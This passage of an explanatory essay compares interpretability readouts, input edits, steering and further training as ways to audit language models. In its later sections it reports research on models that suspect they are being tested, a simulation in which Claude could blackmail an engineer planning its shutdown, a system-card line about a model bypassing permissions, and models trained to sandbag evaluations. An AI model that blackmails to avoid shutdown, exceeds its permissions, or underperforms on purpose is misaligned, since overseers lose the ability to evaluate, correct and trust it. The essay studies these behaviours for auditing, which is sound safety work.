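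Two of the published examples suggest why. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The predictor had to judge whether the recommendation would change if the prompt specified that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that do not, so the predictor correctly concluded that the reminder would have no effect. In the second, Gemma wrote a story about secret charity in response to a tabloid headline about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected". The description at "crew" mentioned only a television show, so the predictor concluded that the word didn't matter, but replacing it with "fans" removed the charity story. In both cases the predictor treated a missing concept as evidence that the edit would do nothing, which is as unreliable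 here as it is with an activation oracle.

A reader of the discussion-forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. They did both. In one task, Gemma called a tool with the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from another tool's default setting, but the descriptions referred to famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Missed causes explain the general tendency to predict "no effect" somewhat better, though a wrong cause can also lead to that prediction, as it did here.

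The same reader suggested that many of these behaviours may be learned correlations that involve little processing for a tool to detect. One case fits this well. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 with *Phineas and Ferb* at the top, it picked that show every time and cited the show's fame in its reasoning. When the show was moved to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30 answers.

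Zhong and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from the planted rules in Pando, where only gradient-based readouts clearly improved predictions. The sparse autoencoder is the only kind of tool that both experiments tested. Pando did not test activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders, and CHIVE tested no gradient method, so it is unknown whether gradients would help predict ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the missing link may require access to weights or circuits, though it may also be present in the activations in a form these tools don't reveal.

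A gradient test seems feasible for randomNum. An auditor could take the point where Gemma states the upper limit, compare the logits for the wrong and right numbers, and see whether "max" and "min" strongly influence the difference. Other behaviour in the collection has no such pair of tokens. One user asked for a comedy and included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the model wrote a story of psychological decline. No single logit measures how dark a story is, so the auditor would have to find another output to take the gradient of.

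The cause here is already in the prompt, unlike a planted secret. The model also represents the hundreds of other words in the prompt, so the cause does not stand out in a readout.

### Training a model to report on itself

A developer could also use the internals by training the model itself to answer such questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about the models' own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, but their AUROC only came within 0.03 of what Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the transcript.

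If a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own state that outsiders lack, it should predict itself better than another model trained on the same examples does. But the researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B, trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role, the observer, using CHIVE's procedure for part of the training data. They tested it on five kinds of misconduct, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, against 0.828 for a more capable outside model that read the transcript and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two other models that received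 the observer's training data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence of privileged access.

The gap makes that evidence look stronger than it is. An outside model without the special training reached 0.828, so the two trained outsiders are a poor guide to what an outsider can achieve. When the methods could reason before answering, the observer only roughly matched the outside model. The oracle's low score also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody combined the oracle with the transcript reader.

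### Generating and choosing hypotheses

Defenders of readouts can reply that CHIVE tests the wrong skill, because the predictor judges whether a proposed cause is correct, whereas an auditor often needs help thinking of one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural-language autoencoders partly for this purpose. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

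Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tool was needed to think of such causes. They described four behaviours from the earlier study to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each, ten times. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
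|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Writes a couplet that rhymes | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer that its reasoning contradicts | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

They expect a frontier model to guess a roughly correct explanation for almost any unexpected behaviour within 10 to 100 tries. If so, the harder task is working out which guess is right, and CHIVE found no uplift there.

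This is a fair challenge to the published cases, though there are only four. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and could have unintentionally made the causes easier to guess. The rhyming case repeated an earlier finding about another Claude model, and the guessing models may have seen that finding in training. A hypothesis can also be useful without being surprising. If an investigator had 50 plausible causes to test, a readout that moved the right one to the top would save a lot of work. But that is a form of discrimination, and CHIVE's predictors did not get this help from their tools.

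The argument also assumes that the auditor already has a behaviour to explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept that readouts can help when she doesn't, for example when she scans many transcripts for unusual tool output or looks for a planted quirk. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents with its tool identified a model's planted motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools.

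### Readouts in system cards

Developers use readouts most for questions whose answers nobody can check. Karvonen and colleagues note that in its system cards (reports on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to study questions such as whether the model silently suspects it is being tested or reasons about how a grader will score it. They add that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

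A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested can make a safety test misleading. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something compromising about him. If Claude refrains from blackmail only because it suspects a test, its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do in a real case. Anthropic found that natural-language autoencoders described such suspicion even in transcripts where Claude never expressed it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data for training.

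The descriptions can be wrong, so Anthropic reads them for themes and tries to use other methods to confirm what it finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compare the descriptions with the model's actual beliefs, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. When they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, they found fewer signs of suspicion in the descriptions.

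That check supports the readings but leaves two gaps. Someone with only the transcripts could probably also tell many of the tests from real conversations, so the pattern alone does not prove that the tool detected anything the transcripts don't show. And even an accurate reading would not establish that the suspicion affected what Claude did, because representing something is different from acting on it, and CHIVE's tools could not distinguish the two.

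In their post on what the results mean for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to statements about belief. Recent system cards include the claim that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a claim about a different situation. Researchers also often read the model's internals after it has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as no more than "suggestive evidence" and, ideally, testing them by changing the prompt or the activations.

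One of the paper's authors defended the tools in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He calls CHIVE a fair test and says its result lowered his opinion of how useful and reliable the tools are. But he thinks the strongest case for using them is when experiments on the input are very difficult, and that CHIVE doesn't test this. For instance, it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone, or to notice a deliberate flaw in work too advanced for people to check. CHIVE includes only behaviour that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off, which favours methods that don't need access to internals.

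The objection is reasonable, since a model that is deceiving a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than one that is confused by parameter names. The researchers' post makes this point too, but no measurement yet supports it. Readouts would be most valuable in cases where nobody could tell whether they had failed, so confidence in them has to come from cases that people can check.

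A developer could reduce the uncertainty without knowing what the model believes. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Anthropic could give a second model the same transcripts without the readouts and ask whether Claude seems to suspect a test. Only suspicions that the second model missed would count as evidence that the readouts helped.

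## Comparing a readout with changing the input or the model

An auditor who can query a model can test directly whether a field matters by changing it and asking again. For the used BMW, she would resubmit the same car as new. If the answer goes from yes to no, condition affects the decision for that car, whatever a readout suggests. Zhong and colleagues themselves used such edits to establish which fields counted as relevant.

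### Counting the queries

A gradient estimates the results of many input edits at once. Pando has ten fields and ten known cases, so changing each field once in each case takes 100 more queries. One backward pass gives a slope for every token in a case, which is enough to score all ten fields. Ten passes cover all ten cases and take roughly as much computation as 10 to 20 queries. The auditor with RelP therefore had rough estimates of the results of up to 100 edits that the transcript baseline could not make. Part of RelP's gain may come from this information, which an auditor without white-box access could get by querying the model with each edit.

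The real edits would also be more informative than the scores. Suppose a depth-4 rule uses four two-valued fields and gives yes at eight of its 16 endings. Changing one of those fields reverses the answer slightly more than half the time on average. If a field can affect the answer, changing it in ten random cases has only about a 1% chance of never reversing the answer. Changing a field outside the rule has no effect, apart from the model's occasional errors. Numerical fields are harder to test, because a random new price lands on the other side of the cutoff only about half the time. Even so, the edits would give stronger evidence than the RelP scores, since the auditor that used those scores missed more than half of the rule's fields at depth 4.

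The auditor can use fewer queries than she would by testing one field at a time. She can take a case that got a yes and a case that got a no, and copy the second case's values into the first for half of the fields in which they differ. The new answer shows which half to divide next. After at most four queries, she has two cases that differ in one field and get different answers. If that field is a risk score of 90 in one case and 10 in the other, she can find the cutoff between them by the same halving in at most seven more queries.

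### When the estimate and the edit disagree

Suppose an edit changes an activation or embedding from a to a + δ, and M is the model's score. The real effect and its gradient estimate are

real effect = M(a + δ) − M(a), estimate = ∇M(a) · δ.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) relates the error in attribution patching to curvature. The leading term of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activations and H contains the second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change.

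The loan model approves only applicants with both a guarantor (a) and a job (b), so its score is a × b. For an applicant with both, each slope is 1, so the gradient predicts that removing both will lower the score by 2. The score falls by only 1, from 1 to 0, because the curvature term adds back 1. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) derives the general result for images, that covering a patch measures the interactions among its parts as well as their separate effects. Saturation and rare triggers are other cases of the same problem.

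The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) used gradients to estimate the effects of changing connections inside a model, and compared the estimates with the measured effects. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were typically about double their size. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients miss real effects where attention is saturated, and proposed recomputing the attention weights exactly before approximating the rest of the model.

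The gradient norm in Pando's readout measures how steeply the score changes in the embedding direction that affects it most, but there may be no word in that direction. The dot product of the gradient and the difference between the embeddings of "new" and "used" would estimate how swapping those words changes the score, still with one backward pass.

An auditor should use the gradient to decide which edits to try first. Testing only the three highest-scoring fields in each of ten cases takes 30 queries, instead of the 100 needed to test every field. She should also spend some queries on low-scoring fields, because a field with a zero gradient may still affect the output.

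Edits can mislead too. Removing a sentence about an applicant's religion also makes the application shorter, and may change its tone. Some behaviour is so unstable that any change affects it. Karvonen and colleagues describe stories in which the protagonist's name changed from Sarah to Anna after minor changes to the prompt. An auditor therefore needs to compare the edit with one that should make no difference.

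### Why Pando and CHIVE forbid edits

Pando fixes the queries to keep the comparison between tools fair, so it doesn't allow edits. Zhong and colleagues say a natural next step is to let the auditor choose her queries, especially for deep rules, where random cases often miss informative branches.

In CHIVE, an edit would have given the predictor the answer. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that success on their test would not be useful in itself, since anyone who can sample from the model can run the experiment. They also don't know the highest score a predictor could reach without running it, because some results may not be predictable from the transcript and activations.

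These rules suit a test of readouts, but an auditor who can run the model has no reason to follow them. For behaviour like Gemma's error about randomNum, she should rename the parameters and sample again. A complete CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in API calls, and successful ones with a cheaper investigating model have cost less than a tenth of that. At those prices, a readout is worth its cost only if it saves a great many experiments or suggests one that nobody would have tried.

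The case for changing the input or the model instead of using a readout is weaker when the auditor has only recorded decisions, when each query is expensive, or when no edit isolates the suspected cause. CHIVE's negative result is only indirect evidence about readouts in the last case.

### What an explanation can save

An explanation can also replace queries, and its value depends heavily on its form. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) analyzed this for two simple kinds of model in *XAudit*. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as gender, meaning that changing only that feature can change the model's decision. The owner keeps the model hidden and answers each query with a decision and an explanation.

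Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If the feature changes the answer in 1% of pairs, she needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one where the answer changes.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income − 2 × debt + 0 × age. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would receive the other decision. For a rejected applicant, that input has more income and less debt, in proportion to the weights, and exactly the same age, so one query shows that the model ignores age. An auditor with white-box access could learn the same thing from one backward pass, because the gradient of the score is (3, −2, 0) for every applicant.

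An anchor explanation gives a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, the auditor learns nothing from that region beyond the decision itself, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of features. With typical anchors, though, the auditor estimated the weights more accurately on an income dataset than without anchors, using less than half as many queries.

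For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the answer, which is also what Pando's faithful models learned to write. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower. These are the results for trees with a maximum depth of 15:

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random testing |
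|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover type | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

The method stops as soon as the feature appears on a path, so it would flag a tree that splits on gender but gives the same output on both branches. Pando's definition of relevance would exclude that case.

These savings depend on the strong assumptions that the auditor knows what kind of model she faces and that the owner's explanations are exact and truthful. A language model is neither a linear classifier nor a tree, and its explanation is text that it learned to produce. Yadav and colleagues show that the benefit can disappear quickly if an owner gives correct decisions but possibly false anchors. Checking an anchor to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 samples, while random testing for an effect of 1% takes on the order of 100, so the auditor would do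 better to ignore the explanations. If every answer comes from a different model, no query can reveal the substitution. An auditor who has the weights can at least compute the gradient herself.

### Changing the activations

With white-box access, the auditor can also change the model's activations while keeping the text the same. In activation patching, she runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and then runs the remaining layers. If copying an activation from the new-car run into the used-car run turns a yes into a no, that activation carries something the decision depends on. In steering, she instead adds a steering vector, which is a direction associated with a concept, to the activations. Both methods directly measure how a change in the activations affects the output.

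Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned steering into an audit for bias. To find a direction for gender, they compared a model's activations on texts that it associated with women and with men. They gave more weight to the texts where the association was stronger. They then removed explicit mentions of gender from the test inputs and changed each activation h to

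h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv.

Here v is the steering vector and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Subtracting ρv̂ removes the input's existing gender signal, and λ sets the new signal, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2. The slope of a straight line fitted to the outputs is the model's sensitivity to gender. The same method measures sensitivity to race.

They tried this on four simulated decisions with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

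- In a judicial task, the model convicts or acquits a defendant, or chooses between life imprisonment and death, with only one sentence of the defendant's speech as evidence.
- In a credit task, it rates 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks.
- In an admissions task, it accepts or rejects students on grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
- In a medical task, it answers board-exam questions about patients.

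The black-box comparison changed the input by stating the applicant's or patient's gender or race, changing the student's name, or switching the defendant's speech between African American Language and White Mainstream English. Both methods found little bias in admissions and medicine, which suggests that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. Their results differed more on credit and trials.

The next table gives the scores for credit, in percentage points. A negative score means the model rates women as bad risks less often than it does men.

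| Model | Gender stated | Most gendered names only | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 | −4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 | −0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 | −1.78 |
| Finance version of Llama 3 | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 | −2.15 |

(In another of their tables, the figures of −1.30 and −1.78 for Qwen are the other way round.)

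For Llama, stating the applicant's gender revealed almost no bias, but steering revealed a clear bias. Cyberey and colleagues checked this result by adding first names to the applications. When they used only the most strongly gendered names, the black-box score approached the steering score. They take this as evidence that steering had detected a real risk, and for Llama the agreement is close. But it also shows that an auditor could have found the bias by choosing better inputs. The original black-box test was a weak baseline, so crediting the whole difference to white-box access would ignore the elicitation confounder. Steering did not save runs either, since testing 11 settings of λ on 1,000 applicants takes 11,000 runs.

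The sizes of the scores are also hard to compare. The black-box score is the difference between two groups, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ. Moving from the masculine end to the feminine end covers two units, so Llama's slope of −5.11 implies a difference of about ten points. That figure depends on how the researchers scaled the vector. They used texts full of gendered language, and a loan application may carry a much weaker gender signal.

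### Whether steering isolates the concept

A steering vector for gender might also alter how the model registers income or debt. To test this, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much each other field contributed to the credit decisions before and after steering. They used the first-order Sobol' index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y),

which is the share of the variation in the output y that field xᵢ explains by itself. Credit history, for example, explained 33% of the variation in Llama's ratings without any mention of gender and 34% under steering. Across the leading fields of all four models, steering changed the index by at most 0.01. Stating the gender changed it by up to 0.02 and adding names by up to 0.07.

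This is good evidence that steering left the rest of the decision largely intact, but much weaker evidence that the vector represents gender. A vector that raised every applicant's score by the same amount would leave all the indices unchanged, whatever it represented.

Two other results give more direct evidence of what the vector represents. The more often parents give a name to girls, the further the name's activation lies in the feminine direction, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. Vectors from two different datasets also usually gave scores with the same sign, though the scores could differ greatly in size. A vector could still pass both checks if it mixed gender with the stereotyped traits and occupations that the researchers deliberately included in their texts. Steering with random directions of the same length, and with directions for related concepts, would test the interpretation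 further.

### Whether the steered model resembles the deployed one

For the judicial task, the table gives the difference in conviction rates in percentage points. A positive score means a higher conviction rate for black defendants.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 |
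| Saul 7B, a legal model | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 |

Cyberey and colleagues present the disagreement between the two black-box tests as a sign that prompts are unreliable. The models may instead actually treat a stated race differently from an implied one, perhaps because their developers trained them to avoid open discrimination. Each test would then be accurate for its own kind of input. Saul's steering result is also fragile, since a second vector from a different layer gave +4.62 instead of +19.66.

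A deployed model acts only on the activations that its inputs produce. Comparing conviction rates across the tested dialects is therefore better evidence than steering of how these models would treat defendants who speak them, and three of the four models convicted speakers of African American Language slightly less often. The steering result shows that conviction rates would rise if something moved the activations further in the steered direction. Names did move them that way in the credit decisions, but stating the defendant's race lowered conviction rates.

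Steering can also push a model into states that no ordinary input would produce, as the false confessions in AuditBench suggest. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) examines a related problem with interventions that researchers train to have an effect. A token with an attention weight of 1% becomes influential only if its attention score rises by about ln 100, or 4.6. A learned direction can raise the score that much when swapping in a whole activation from another run does not, so it can make an effect look larger than it is. Cyberey and colleagues obtained their vectors differently, so this result may not apply to them. Still, patching has an advantage because the model produced the copied activation itself, even if the combination with the rest of the run is new.

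An auditor who steers a model should measure how far real inputs move the activations along the steering vector and keep the steering strength λ within that range. If steering has an effect, she should look for an input that reproduces it. If no input does, she has learned something about the model's internal structure, but she doesn't yet have evidence that the model treats anyone unfairly.

### Further training as a test

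The auditor can also change the weights. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed, and another team had to identify which ones. In the first phase, the investigators relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and classified one of the five models correctly. Classifiers that detect signs of deception in the activations gave some useful evidence, but harmless quirks also triggered them.

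In the second phase, the investigators could train the models further. A small amount of training on correct answers restored the full performance of every underperforming model, which prompting had not done reliably. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. The investigators still classified only two of the five correctly.

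Further training was therefore better at recovering a hidden ability than at showing that someone had hidden it. That may be enough for an auditor who only needs to know what a model could do. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. One team's results on so few models also cannot establish how often any of these methods would succeed.
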